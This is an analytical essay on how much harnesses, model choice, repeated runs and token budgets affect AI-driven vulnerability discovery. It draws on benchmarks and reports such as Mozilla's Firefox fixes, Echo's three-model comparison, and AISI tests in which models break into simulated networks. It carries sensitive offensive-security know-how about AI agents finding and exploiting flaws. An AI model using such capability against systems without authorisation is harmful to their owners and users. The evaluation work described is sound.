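Aikido's *Move over, Mythos*, by Durnas, gives a second fourfold figure. It says that researchers at the University of California, Santa Barbara (UCSB) ran Claude Opus 4.6 on the same tasks in different harnesses, and that the best harness passed four times as many tests as the worst. Durnas uses this to argue that the harness matters more than the model in finding vulnerabilities, but does not name the study.

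The most likely source is *Synthesizing Multi-Agent Harnesses for Vulnerability Discovery*, by Liu and colleagues at UCSB, the security company Fuzzland and UC San Diego. *Automated Harness Synthesis* (2026), a developer's article, describes the paper's system, AgentFlow, as a program that writes harnesses. AgentFlow proposes a harness, runs it, uses test results and crash reports to identify what went wrong, and proposes a better one.

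Despite the paper's title, its benchmark score comes from TerminalBench-2, a collection of general command-line tasks that are mostly unrelated to security. AgentFlow scored 84.3%, which was 2.9 points above one rival harness and 7.9 above another. *Harness Performance on Terminal-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.6 scored between 58.0% and 81.8% on the same benchmark depending on the harness, a factor of 1.4. For a fourfold spread, the weakest harness would have to pass only about a fifth of the tasks.

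A harness that AgentFlow wrote found ten previously unknown flaws in Google's Chrome browser, two of them critical. The paper doesn't mention any other harness that searched Chrome with the same model, so readers can't tell from this result how much the harness contributed.

Durnas then compares the fourfold spread between the best and worst harnesses with a gap of about one percentage point between the leading models on coding benchmarks. The second figure leaves out the weaker models. The gap between the best and worst models would also be large, as it is in Semgrep's raw results.

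### A plain request beats a security command

*How Deterministic SAST and AI Security Agents Divide the Work* (Tal, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a more tightly controlled test of nine set-ups on 108 flaws in 20 open-source web applications. All the authors work at Snyk, which sells a static analyser. A finding counted only if it named the right kind of flaw and located it within two lines. For most flaws, it had to locate both where the attacker's data enters and where that data does damage.

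One set-up was Claude Code's built-in security-review command, which replaces the user's request with Anthropic's instructions for a security review. In the version Snyk tested, these instructions exclude flaws that let a crafted input make a text search run extremely slowly. Under the same instructions, the model should report two other classes of flaw only when it is extremely confident. These are open redirects, where a link to a trusted site sends the visitor on to an address the attacker chose, and prototype pollution, a way of tampering with properties that all objects in a JavaScript program share.

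Snyk then replaced the command with a plain audit prompt, keeping the same model (Opus 5), coding agent and effort. The results cover the 19 applications on which this run finished.

| Flaws | Plain audit prompt | Security-review command |
|---|---|---|
| In the three restricted classes | 16 of 20 | 9 of 20 |
| Cross-site scripting in React and Angular applications | 6 of 7 | 5 of 7 |
| All others | 71 of 78 | 69 of 78 |
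| **Total** | **93 of 105** | **83 of 105** |

In the restricted classes, the plain prompt found seven flaws that the other run missed, and the other run found none that the plain prompt missed. If neither were better, a 7–0 split in either direction would occur about 1.6% of the time. Tal and colleagues had decided in advance what result would support their explanation. Still, each set-up had only one run, and the two runs were about a month apart.

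The security-specific instructions therefore reduced recall, almost entirely in the classes they restrict. This is partly intentional, since the restrictions exist to spare developers false alarms, and some teams would accept the trade-off. But the model would score lower on a benchmark that counts flaws because of a rule in its harness. Snyk has an interest in showing that AI reviewers miss flaws, but the plain prompt also beat Snyk's own analyser, 93 to 87, which makes the result more believable.

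### Small and large differences in academic tests

Researchers who compare general harnesses with one another mostly find small differences. *SecProbe* (2026) tests whether agents can find and repair vulnerabilities in 353 tasks. DeepSeek-V4 Pro passed 23.80% of them in one general harness and 24.93% in another, a difference of four tasks. The strongest and weakest combinations of model and harness were nearly 20 percentage points apart.

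Two studies of ordinary programming tasks help explain how such results arise. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) ran several models in Claude Code and two open-source harnesses. On its largest task set, eight of the twelve differences between harnesses for the same model were within five points, and no harness led consistently. One difference of 3.4 points was statistically significant within a single run, but the size of a difference was not stable from run to run, so a researcher with only one run could have reported an effect that another run might not reproduce.

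An average difference near zero can also hide large effects that cancel out. In *Harness or Model?* (2026), two harnesses running Claude Opus differed by only 1.25 points over 80 tasks. One was 9.0 points behind on the 61 tasks taken from software repositories but 23.7 points ahead on the 19 contest problems. With a large enough share of contest problems, that harness would have been well ahead overall.

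Unlike these studies, which compare one general harness with another, *ChainAgent* (2026) compares a security harness with a general one, Codex. The security harness searches PHP web applications for flaws that an attacker could combine into a larger attack. With DeepSeek-v4-Flash as the model, it found 136 real vulnerabilities, compared with 58 for Codex, and had higher precision. With Qwen-3.8-Flash, it found 132 and Codex came closer, so the size of the security harness's advantage depended on the model.

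Many other benchmarks cannot separate the effect of the model from that of the harness. *SEC-bench Pro* (2026), for example, compares the effort of GPT-5.5 in Codex with that of Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, so both change at once.

| Test | Model | General set-up | Security set-up | Who ran it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semgrep, June, F1 on IDORs | GPT-5.5 | 20% | 61% | The harness's maker |
| Semgrep, June, F1 on IDORs | Opus 4.8 | 28% | 53% | The harness's maker |
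| Escape, two applications | Opus 4.8; Cascade uses several | 15 flaws | 56 flaws | The harness's maker |
| *ChainAgent*, PHP applications | DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 58 flaws | 136 flaws | The harness's makers |
| Tal and colleagues, 19 applications | Opus 5 | 93 of 105 | 83 of 105 | A company that makes neither |

In every row where the security set-up did better, its maker ran the test. The results may still be correct, and biased scoring alone is unlikely to explain gains this large. But makers choose tasks that suit their tools, and they have spent months tuning their own set-up, while the one they compare it with typically gets only a prompt.

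### Taking a harness apart

Even a fair comparison of two harnesses measures only the overall effect of each. An ablation removes one part at a time and measures what changes. If a harness finds 50 flaws with its planning stage and 48 without it, that stage adds little when all the other parts are in place.

That last condition matters when two parts do the same job. Suppose a search produces 100 false alarms, and each of two independent checks catches 90% of them. With both checks, one false alarm is left. Removing either check leaves 10, so each looks fairly unimportant, but removing both leaves 100. A good ablation therefore also tests removing some parts together.

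*How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (Galea Curmi and Wilde, 2026) comes closest to an ablation of a security harness. Galea Curmi and Wilde, who both work at the investment firm Georgian, used DeepSec, an open-source scanner from Vercel. DeepSec picks out suspicious files by pattern matching, has a model investigate them, and then has the same model recheck its findings. Galea Curmi and Wilde ran it on a real program that had about 150 candidate files and flaws that were not yet public. They kept the first and last stages fixed and changed what the model saw in the middle one.

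The minimal prompt simply asks for vulnerabilities. The engineered prompt adds a role, a table of flaw types, and guidance on avoiding false positives. A third version adds a map of the code, built by the analysis tool CodeQL, that shows which functions call which and how outside data reaches them. The table gives the number of confirmed security flaws, averaged over two runs, with the cost per run in brackets. A staged review confirmed the flaws, partly by using models and partly by running tests.

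| Model | Minimal prompt | Engineered prompt | Engineered prompt and code map |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.0 ($99.70) | 86.5 ($108.20) | 80.0 ($107.30) |
| Composer-2.5 | 72.5 ($6.40) | 91.5 ($19.90) | 87.0 ($5.10) |
| GLM-5.1 | 30.5 ($13.30) | 71.5 ($70.80) | 42.0 ($24.10) |
| Gemma-4-31B | 13.0 ($0.12) | 21.0 ($0.22) | 25.5 ($0.25) |

The headline result compares the first column with the last. By that comparison, the harness nearly doubled the yield of Gemma, a small model, and made no difference to that of GPT-5.5, the strongest of the four. The middle column separates the effects of the harness's parts. The engineered prompt helped every model, but adding the code map helped only Gemma. The other three models' yields fell after the map was added, and GLM-5.1's fell especially sharply.

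The costs suggest that something else also changed. Runs with the engineered prompt alone cost about three times as much for GLM-5.1, and about four times as much for Composer-2.5, as runs with the same prompt and the map, even though the map makes the prompt longer. Some of the difference may come from billing, since the study mixes actual charges with estimates. But if the models did more work in the runs without the map, that could account for part of the engineered prompt's apparent gain. Two runs are also a small sample, because a model's yield with the minimal prompt could shift by a third from one run to the next.

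A smaller test on 21 known flaws in C and C++ programs, taken from the CyberGym benchmark, found the opposite effect for the code map. Each of the four models found one or two more flaws with the map, raising their combined total from 43 to 49 out of 84. In this test each model already had the right file, which left less for the rest of the harness to do.

In the same study, the rechecking stage also threw out real flaws. Of 1,232 reports that models rejected as wrong, a later review judged 680 to be correct. Many of the 680 described flaws that the run had kept in other reports, so the net loss was about 10% of the real flaws found.

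File selection can cause a harness to miss far more flaws. Tal and colleagues also ran DeepSec and found that its pattern matching selected a relevant file for only 56 of the 108 flaws before any model ran. No model in that harness could be expected to find much more than half of them. Galea Curmi and Wilde's versions all shared this stage, so any file it missed reached none of them.

Two attempts to give a model more analysis of the code did not improve its results. When Tal and colleagues required Opus 5 to consult Snyk's analyser, its average recall was 75%, against 76% without. The analyser alone had scored 82%, so the agent must have left out some flaws that the analyser had reported. Include Security's tester supplied traces of how data moves between files and saw no change in the results. Naming a few built-in functions that can lead to one type of flaw did help. It uncovered a real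 bug that every earlier run had missed, though it also added a couple of false alarms.

The three sources used different models and code, but in each, changing the wording of the instructions had a clearer effect than adding information about the program. Instructions are also the easiest part of a harness to copy into a general coding agent.

A harness's name is also not enough to predict its performance. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the model, DeepSec reported only 10 findings across Snyk's 20 applications, one of which matched a known flaw. Galea Curmi and Wilde's DeepSec pipeline, using the same model, averaged 95 confirmed flaws on a single program. The targets and scoring differed, but such a wide gap suggests that the model barely functioned in Snyk's set-up.

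*MetaVul* (2026) searches automatically for a better harness, rather than removing parts of one as ablation does. One agent rewrites the harness, and a second, which shares no memory with the first, tests the new version on pairs of functions with and without flaws. With Opus 4.6 fixed as the model, this raised the share of pairs judged correctly by up to 23.3 percentage points on the examples used for tuning. The gains carried over to Opus 5, which is some evidence that the harness doesn't merely suit one model. But the search may change many things at once, and the task is to judge functions already picked out, not to look for flaws across a program.

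None of these studies removes the stages of a complete security harness one at a time, and Cloudflare has not published a controlled test of this kind for its own harness.

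## What changes when the harness stays the same and the model differs?

Running a different model in an existing harness usually takes little work, and in 2026 several companies and researchers did this. Changing the model changed which flaws they found, and often how many. But few of the published comparisons changed only the model.

### Three models with little overlap

Echo, which sells security-hardened open-source software, ran three models in one vulnerability-hunting framework: Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3, a Chinese model that anyone can download. The targets were two Java libraries and a JavaScript package, which Echo has not named because their maintainers are still dealing with the flaws. Smith (2026), who interviewed Echo's researcher Yuval Saggie, reports in *Three AI Models Scanned the Same Code. Their Bug Lists Barely Overlapped* that each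 model ran once on each project.

The three models produced 446 findings. Mitchell (2026), in *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws*, describes how Echo then removed duplicates, false positives, documented behaviour and problems that no attacker could reach. This left 121 distinct candidates, of which 100 were reported by only one model each, 20 by two models, and one by all three.

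Many of these candidates are unconfirmed. Echo tried to exploit only the 55 that the models had rated High or Critical. Of these, 31 kept a High rating, 11 worked but did less damage than the model had predicted, and 13 did not work. Echo reported in its press release, published by IT Business Net as *Three Leading AI Models Hunted the Same Code for Vulnerabilities* (2026), that only 26% of the findings held up at High or Critical severity. That figure is 31 out of all 121 findings, including the 66 that the models had not rated High or Critical. Saggie told Smith that 31 out of 55, or 56%, is the fairer measure.

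GLM-5.3 wrote the test exploits for all three models' findings. This held every finding to the same standard, but Echo considered GLM-5.3 the least reliable of the three at judging what an attacker could exploit. Some of the 13 failures may therefore be real flaws for which GLM-5.3 couldn't write a working exploit.

All three models reported eight problems in common before filtering, and Echo's filter removed seven of them. Agreement between models was therefore a poor sign that a problem was a real vulnerability. The models may share mistakes or all flag the same odd but documented behaviour.

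No model was best on every project. Mythos had the most validated findings overall, GPT-5.6 Sol led on one project, and GLM-5.3 found validated flaws that the other two missed. The Mythos runs cost about $303, compared with $30 for GPT-5.6 Sol and $22 for GLM-5.3. Echo concludes that companies should use several models, as its own product does.

### How many flaws did all three models miss?

Small overlap suggests that many flaws remain. If three people each search a field for coins and hardly ever find the same ones, the field probably holds many more. Ecologists use the Chao lower bound to make this kind of estimate for the species that a survey missed. If *t* searches find *S* distinct items, of which *f*₁ turned up in one search and *f*₂ in two, the estimated total is at least

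*S* + ((*t* − 1)/*t*) × *f*₁²/(2*f*₂).

For Echo's three models, this gives 121 + (2/3) × 100²/(2 × 20), or about 288 candidates. All three models would have missed about 167 of them.

A simple calculation shows where the number comes from. Suppose there are *N* candidates and each of three models independently has the same chance *p* of finding any one of them. The expected number found by exactly one model is 3*Np*(1 − *p*)², and the expected number found by exactly two is 3*Np*²(1 − *p*). The ratio of the second to the first is *p*/(1 − *p*). In Echo's results that ratio is 20/100, so *p* is 1/6 and *N* is 288. Each model would then find about 48 candidates, and all three would have one or two in common. Echo's models found an average of 47.7 each and had one in common.

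Echo's results are therefore close to what three equally good searchers would produce if each found a random sixth of the candidates. The models need not have different strengths to produce this pattern, since three runs of the same model could also produce it if each run took a different path through the code.

Echo ran each model only once per project, so its results don't show whether switching models adds more than running the same model again. On average, any two of its models had about eight candidates in common. If two Mythos runs on the same code also had about eight in common, a second Mythos run would add as much as a run with another model. If they had 30 in common, Mythos would be missing many of the same flaws each time, and a different model would add more. Saggie says that GLM-5.3 missed one flaw because it never opened that part of the code, and that GPT-5.6 Sol read the right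 code but was looking for another kind of attack. Either model might have behaved differently on a second run.

Other tests show that identical runs can vary a lot. Snyk found that nearly half of the vulnerability reports from language models appeared in only one of five identical scans. PentesterLab (2026) summarises an Aikido test in which ten models each searched three times for 32 known flaws. Pooling the three runs substantially improved coverage for most models. The security consultancy SRLabs compared four models on two codebases and found that none caught all 53 categories of flaw. It attributes this to the models' different strengths, such as GLM-5's skill at tracing data through a program. Repeated runs are also needed to show that such differences persist.

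The estimate of 288 also assumes that every candidate is real and that Echo correctly matched reports of the same flaw. Errors in either would make the estimate too high:

- In Echo's exploit tests, 13 of 55 findings (24%) failed. If 24 of the 100 candidates from a single model were false alarms and all the others were real, the estimate would fall to about 193.
- If Echo had failed to match ten pairs of reports, 20 of the single-model candidates would really be ten flaws that two models had found. The estimate would then be about 182.

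The formula also assumes that the searches are independent. Some flaws are easier to find than others, which makes the models' findings overlap more, so the formula underestimates how many flaws remain. It can also overestimate the remainder when models specialise. If each model could find only its own kind of flaw and found nearly all of them, their findings would hardly overlap, and the formula would predict many remaining flaws when few were left. The figure of 288 is too uncertain to use as a count of undiscovered flaws in these projects.

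### Firefox before and after Mythos Preview

Mozilla has published the largest results from running several models in one harness. According to its April announcement, quoted in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (Schneier, 2026), a search with Claude Opus 4.6 led to fixes for 22 security-sensitive bugs in Firefox 148, and a later one with an early version of Mythos Preview led to fixes for 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150. The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic's Mythos* says that Mythos found more than twelve times as many as Opus 4.6.

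However, the harness changed between the two searches. Mozilla explains in *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*, published in May, that Anthropic sent it a first set of bugs in February. After fixing them, Mozilla built its own harness on top of its fuzzing systems. Its engineers first used this harness with Opus 4.6 to look for sandbox escapes, which let an attacker break out of the restricted process that displays web pages. They adjusted the prompts as they watched the runs, then ran many jobs in parallel, each on one file. Mozilla says that Opus 4.6 found "an impressive amount" of unknown vulnerabilities with this harness, but gives no number. By the time Mythos Preview arrived, Mozilla had a tuned harness and a process for handling the results.

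Mozilla's breakdown of the 423 security bugs it fixed in April allows a better comparison. Three of the figures below are approximate because Mozilla described 111 of the bugs as falling into three roughly equal groups.

| Source of the bug | Fixes in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Mozilla's harness with Mythos Preview, fixed in Firefox 150 | 271 |
| Mozilla's harness with Mythos Preview, fixed in other releases | About 37 |
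| Mozilla's harness with other models | About 37 |
| Fuzzing and other internal methods | About 37 |
| Reports from outside Mozilla | 41 |

Within Mozilla's harness, Mythos Preview accounted for about 308 fixes, roughly eight times as many as the 37 or so from all other models combined. Mozilla does not say how many runs each model had or how much they cost, and it counts bugs by when it fixed them, not when it found them. But Opus 4.6 had searched first, so Mythos Preview had fewer easy bugs left to find. The new model very probably made a large difference, though how large is unclear.

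The number of fixes had also risen before Firefox 150. Mozilla fixed 20 to 30 security bugs a month in 2025, and more than 60 a month in February and March 2026. Some of this increase probably came from Opus 4.6 and the new harness, and some from a growing number of outside reports. Mozilla credits its overall progress to more capable models and better techniques for using them. It says a better model helps at every stage, because it finds more possible bugs, writes better test cases and explains the problems more clearly.

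Mozilla also counts its results differently from curl. It groups bugs found by its own staff under shared CVEs, so three CVEs cover 316 bugs in Firefox 150. Comparing CVE counts could therefore wrongly suggest that AISLE's 35 curl flaws far outnumber the bugs Mythos Preview found in Firefox. Mozilla graded 180 of the 271 bugs high, 80 moderate and 11 low. It usually grades a bug high because of the type of crash, without checking whether an attacker could build a working exploit.

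Anthropic's OSS Scanner also performed very differently on different code. *Myths in R2Land* (pancake, 2026) reports that the maintainer of radare2, a tool for analysing compiled programs, received 372 reports from the scanner and found no false positives. These came after the maintainer had fixed all the bugs reported earlier in the year through OpenAI's Daybreak programme. Curl's maintainers received 45 vulnerability reports from the scanner and accepted five. The radare2 maintainer credits the Mythos model, a prompt written with help from GPT-6.1, and Anthropic's private harness, which runs the program and reproduces each crash. The result can't show how much each of the three contributed.

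### Provos's workflow with three models

In *Finding Zero-Days with Any Model*, security researcher Niels Provos argues that the ability to find new vulnerabilities lies in the harness and does not require a restricted model such as Mythos Preview. He describes tests with IronCurtain, an open-source research framework. Its vulnerability workflow has a central agent that decides which specialised agent acts next. The central agent never reads the target's source code and relies on a running journal of the other agents' work.

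The first target was the OpenBSD flaw that Anthropic had publicised. Provos had added the code, including the bug, to OpenBSD in 1998 and knew it well. An early version of the workflow, with Claude Sonnet 4.6, identified the bug but could not demonstrate it. Provos then confirmed it with Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, but had to guide the model manually. This test shows that a public model could recognise the flaw, but Provos already knew which code contained it.

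The later results are better evidence because nobody had reported those flaws. With Opus 4.6, the improved workflow found a vulnerability in a widely used media framework, although Provos had to help with the final demonstration. With GLM 5.1, an open-weight Chinese model, it found an 18-year-old flaw in another library. The target also changed for the GLM 5.1 run, although Provos writes that "only the model changed". Because each of the three models had a different target, the results do not show which model is best or how much Mythos Preview would have added.

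One investigation used about 10 million tokens and cost roughly $150 with Opus or $30 with Sonnet, according to APNIC, the Asia-Pacific internet registry, which republished the article. GLM 5.1 averaged 27 million tokens over five runs because it needed more attempts to reach a conclusion, but its lower price brought the cost close to Sonnet's. A smaller version of Qwen 3.5 could not run the workflow.

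Provos accepts that model quality limits what a harness can achieve. His results support the claim that several models can find some real flaws when run in his harness, which is narrower than the claim in his headline. They do not show how many more flaws a stronger model would find.

### XBOW's test of Mythos Preview

XBOW, which sells automated penetration testing, tested several models on the same web applications (Ziegler, 2026, *Mythos for Offensive Security*). It ran its agents against versions of open-source applications with known vulnerabilities. A model passed a case only if it demonstrated the vulnerability within 80 actions, such as running a script.

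Mythos Preview missed 42% fewer cases than Opus 4.6, and 55% fewer when both models could read the source code. If Opus 4.6 had missed 40 of 100 cases, 42% fewer would mean Mythos Preview missed about 23. Its lead over GPT-5.5 was smaller for the same number of actions.

Ziegler gets a clearer lead for Mythos Preview by limiting the models to the same number of output tokens and plotting the odds of success, which are the pass rate divided by the failure rate. Odds make differences between strong models look larger. For example, raising the pass rate from 80% to 90% more than doubles the odds, from 4:1 to 9:1.

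Mythos Preview was ahead for a given number of tokens, but it fell behind when XBOW compared the models at the same estimated cost. On XBOW's benchmarks, a cheaper model could run for longer and be more accurate for less money. Ziegler thinks that giving GPT-5.5 as much time as it needs is often the better option.

Mythos Preview's advantage also depended on what the harness provided. All the models did worse without access to the running website, but Mythos Preview lost less than the others, and its lead over Opus 4.6 grew when both had the source code. A company whose harness supplies source code would therefore gain more from switching to Mythos Preview than one that tests only live sites. XBOW sells tests of live sites, so it has an interest in showing that live access matters.

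Epoch AI combined about fifteen public cybersecurity benchmarks and estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, compared with two to three months for GPT-5.5. These benchmarks mostly test how well a model builds exploits, so they are weaker evidence of how well it finds flaws.

### Is the model a replaceable part?

Mozilla calls changing models in its harness "trivial", but Mythos Preview found far more bugs there than other models did. This supports calling models replaceable in the sense that engineers can easily swap them, but not in the stronger sense that the results stay the same.

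Cloudflare also calls the harness "the bit that lasts" and advises companies to design theirs to work with any model. This advice makes sense because the choice of model matters and models keep changing. Cloudflare itself uses whichever leading model currently suits it best, and it reports that different models find different shares of the bugs in the same code.

Measuring only precision can also make models look more interchangeable than they are. Semgrep's *GLM-5.3 delivers Opus 4.8-level cybersecurity results at a fraction of the cost* reports precision of roughly 70–90% for most of the models it tested. But recall was 13–17% for GLM-5.3 and versions of Grok 4.6, and 6.7% for DeepSeek V4 Flash.

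Stronger models did better in Mozilla's and XBOW's own harnesses, but this does not always hold. When the security company Hacktron tested models on a codebase with 15 known flaws, Opus 4.8 found six. The open-weight models DeepSeek V4 and GLM 5.2 found eight and seven, and the older Sonnet 4.6 also did better than Opus 4.8. Hacktron is not sure why, but suggests that safety restrictions interfered with the model's work or that its reasoning led it to reject correct findings. The differences are also small enough to be chance. A stronger model is likely to do better on average, but a company can't assume that it will do better in its own harness.

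### When a harness suits one model better than another

How much a harness helps can depend on the model inside it, an effect statisticians call an interaction. A harness tuned to one model may contain instructions that correct that model's weaknesses, and another model may not need those instructions or may follow them differently.

XBOW tested how well models judge whether a script is safe to run on a customer's website. Haiku 4.5, a small and older model, judged 90.1% of cases correctly, compared with 81.2% for Opus 4.6 and 77.8% for Mythos Preview. XBOW had optimised the prompts for Haiku 4.5, which may have helped it. According to Ziegler, Mythos Preview tended to follow the letter of the rules where Opus 4.6 followed their intent, so more precise rules might have helped Mythos Preview. XBOW left Opus 4.7 out of its main chart because that model interacts with XBOW's system in an unusual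 way, which makes a limit on actions a less useful measure.

Changing the harness can even reverse which model scores higher. In Semgrep's June test on missing access checks, Opus 4.8 scored higher than GPT-5.5 outside Semgrep's harness but lower inside it, though each score came from a single run. In *Two Open Models vs the Security Benchmark That Humbles the Frontier*, shmulc gave three models a short extract of code, the whole file, or the whole repository with tools. The two stronger models did worse as they saw more code, while an older Llama model did better. The test had only 15 cases, so each one moved a score by almost seven percentage points.

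A made-up example shows why such effects make comparisons hard to interpret. The table shows how many flaws two models find in the same program when run in a general coding agent and when run in a security harness tuned to model A.

| | General coding agent | Security harness |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 20 | 50 |
| Model B | 30 | 35 |

Model A finds 30 more flaws in the harness than in the coding agent, while model B finds only five more. A company that tested both models only in its own harness would conclude that A was better, but a user of the coding agent would conclude that B was.

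Let *m* be the gain from switching from A to B in the coding agent, and *h* the gain from moving A into the harness. Let the interaction *i* be the gain from making both changes minus the sum of *m* and *h*. The four scores are 20, 20 + *m*, 20 + *h* and 20 + *m* + *h* + *i*. In this example, *m* is 10, *h* is 30 and *i* is −25.

Suppose someone publishes only two results, 50 flaws for model A in the harness and 30 for model B in the coding agent. The difference is *h* − *m*, or 20. It could mean that the harness helps find 20 more flaws and the models are equally good, or that the harness adds nothing and model A finds 20 more flaws than model B in either setup. Separating the two effects requires at least one more of the four results, and measuring the interaction requires all four, which is why a fair test runs several models in several harnesses. AISLE's lead over Mythos on curl comes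 from comparing only two combinations of model and harness.

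## How much of a result comes from budget, repeated runs and people?

AISLE's and Mythos's searches of curl also had different operators, and probably differed in number of runs and cost. A different operator, more runs or a larger budget can each produce a longer list of flaws from the same model and code.

### What repetition adds

A language model can answer the same request differently each time, so a flaw that one run misses may turn up in the next. If each run independently has a probability *p* of finding a particular flaw, the chance that at least one of *k* runs finds it is

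1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

A flaw that a model finds in 10% of runs has a 65% chance of being found at least once in ten runs, 88% in twenty and 90% in 22. A harness that sends hundreds of agents over the same code can therefore beat a single session with the same model through repetition alone.

The formula applies to one flaw at a time, and an average over many flaws can mislead. Suppose a program has 20 flaws, and a model has a 20% chance of finding each of the first ten in any run but can never find the other ten. It finds 10% of the flaws in an average run, but twenty runs together will find only about half of them, and more runs will add almost nothing.

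On 1 December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published an extreme case in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*. The test used a simulated network with no deliberately planted way in. Both Astra models broke into it in every completed run, and GPT-5.6 Sol never did. A few more runs with GPT-5.6 Sol would probably not have closed that gap.

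Repeated runs also add false alarms. If each run raises 20 different ones, ten runs raise 200, while the number of real flaws found levels off. False alarms accumulate more slowly if the model keeps making the same mistakes. In ZeroPath's test, *Benchmarking Opus 4.6 For Vuln Detection*, Walker (2026) found that Opus 4.6 could detect up to a quarter of the flaws in single C functions, but with many false alarms and inconsistent results between runs. Repeated runs would probably find more of the flaws, but someone would have to dismiss more false alarms.

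A harness can also repeat the check instead of the search, and keep a finding only if most checks accept it. If each of three independent checks accepts a finding with probability *q*, a majority accepts it with probability 3*q*² − 2*q*³. So if a single check has a 70% chance of accepting a real flaw and a 30% chance of accepting a false one, majority voting changes those chances to about 78% and 22%. But if a real flaw is so hard to recognise that a single check has only a 30% chance of accepting it, voting lowers that chance to about 22% too.

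### A miss that disappeared on a second try

clearbluejar ran into both effects when repeating AISLE's experiment with nano-analyzer, the small scanner that examines every file. The test used two models that anyone can download, Gemma 4 31B and GPT-OSS-20B, on about 50 files around the FreeBSD flaw that Anthropic had publicised.

Neither scan reported the flaw. The Gemma scan ruled out the overflow based on a length check that the code does not contain. The GPT-OSS-20B scan detected the overflow, but its three review rounds rated it uncertain, valid and uncertain, and the scanner dropped the finding.

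Gemma found the overflow in all 17 of clearbluejar's repeat scans of the flawed file, so its original scan was the only miss in 18. GPT-OSS-20B's finding passed 11 of 14 further reviews. These results count against the first impression that the models were too weak. Semgrep's June benchmark and Echo's three-model comparison each relied on single runs, so they could contain unnoticed misses like Gemma's.

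Of the 30 findings that remained after Gemma's first scan, 29 were false alarms. Gemma caught the FreeBSD flaw in 17 of its 18 scans of that file. At that rate, a second scan would raise the chance of catching it from about 94% to 99.7%, but it might also add another 30 findings to read.

Adding a stage in which the same model checked whether an attacker could reach each reported flaw helped more. It cut Gemma's list from 30 findings to 5 and GPT-OSS-20B's from 21 to 4. When clearbluejar gave it a report of the FreeBSD flaw, the stage kept the report in all five trials. However, clearbluejar does not say whether the stage kept the one real defect among Gemma's 30 findings. The stage may also do less well on other code, because clearbluejar added it after reading those findings.

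### Many cheap runs or one expensive run?

Hacktron argues that running a small model many times is better value than running a large one once. It tested eight models in its own harness on two login-bypass flaws it had already discovered in oauth2-proxy, a program that handles logins for websites. The last two columns apply the formula to flaw A, rounding up to whole runs.

| Model | Found flaw A | Found flaw B | Cost per run | Findings per run | Runs and cost for a 90% chance of finding A | Findings by then, at most |
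|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7 of 7 | 5 of 7 | $79 | 260 | 1 run, $79 | 260 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5 of 6 | 2 of 6 | $122 | 1,120 | 2 runs, $244 | 2,240 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 | $7.30 | 180 | Never found | – |
| GPT-5.4 | 7 of 10 | 4 of 10 | $12 | 30 | 2 runs, $24 | 60 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 7 of 10 | 6 of 10 | $10 | 490 | 2 runs, $20 | 980 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 1 of 10 | 3 of 10 | $2.80 | 78 | 22 runs, $62 | 1,716 |
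| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 of 8 | 6 of 8 | $55 | 390 | 2 runs, $110 | 780 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | $3.70 | 264 | 1 run, $3.70 | 264 |

On model fees alone, the results mostly support Hacktron. Even GPT-5.4-nano, which found flaw A in only one of ten runs, would reach a 90% chance of finding it for less than the cost of one Opus 4.6 run. But Hacktron stopped before its validation stage and did not count false alarms. GPT-5.4-nano's 22 runs could leave about 1,700 findings to check, compared with 260 for Opus. If those findings were all different, GPT-5.4-nano's $17 advantage would disappear once checking each one cost more than about one cent.

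The number of runs needed is also very uncertain. GPT-5.4-nano's one success in ten runs is compatible, at the 95% level, with a true success rate anywhere from 2% to 40%, so the model might need as few as 5 runs or as many as 128. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's excellent result may partly reflect the harness, because Hacktron says it used small models like Flash more often during development and may have unintentionally tuned its prompts to them.

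Some of the variation between runs came from the prompt rather than the model. Flaw A matters only when oauth2-proxy runs as a helper to another web server. Hacktron's harness included documentation about this arrangement in the prompt for a run that found the flaw, but the prompt was less clear in a run that missed it. Without that information, a model could reasonably classify the code as harmless, and rerunning it with the same prompt would not help much.

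Hacktron still recommends large models when a skilled person is guiding the search, and found them more accurate at validating complex flaws.

### Longer runs

A bigger budget can also allow one longer attempt. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with the security company Irregular, reports that models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Success grew roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. If each doubling adds three points, going from 10 to 20 million tokens takes 10 million more tokens, and gaining the next three points takes another 20 million. Runs with the 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average.

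McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested ten models on 71 security puzzles that require breaking into a system to retrieve a hidden string. All ten were still improving when the budget reached 50 million tokens. In a longer simulated attack on a company network, three of five models were still improving at 100 million. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports gains of up to 59% when the budget rose from 10 million to 100 million tokens.

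Newer models also gain more from a large budget. AISI's *More compute, more capability* measures the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with an 80% success rate. For one recent model, this rose from about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens to about four hours with 50 million. A test with a small budget can therefore understate the gap between a new model and an old one.

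These results probably overstate what extra tokens would add on a program like curl. Every puzzle had a solution, and the model received automatic feedback on whether it had succeeded, so it could keep trying until it did. Someone searching for unknown flaws doesn't know whether any remain. A crash detector gives similar feedback, but only for memory errors.

Equal token budgets can also mean unequal spending. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On tasks that Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 both solved every time, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. This comparison leaves out tasks that only one of them could solve, where the cheaper model may not be a substitute.

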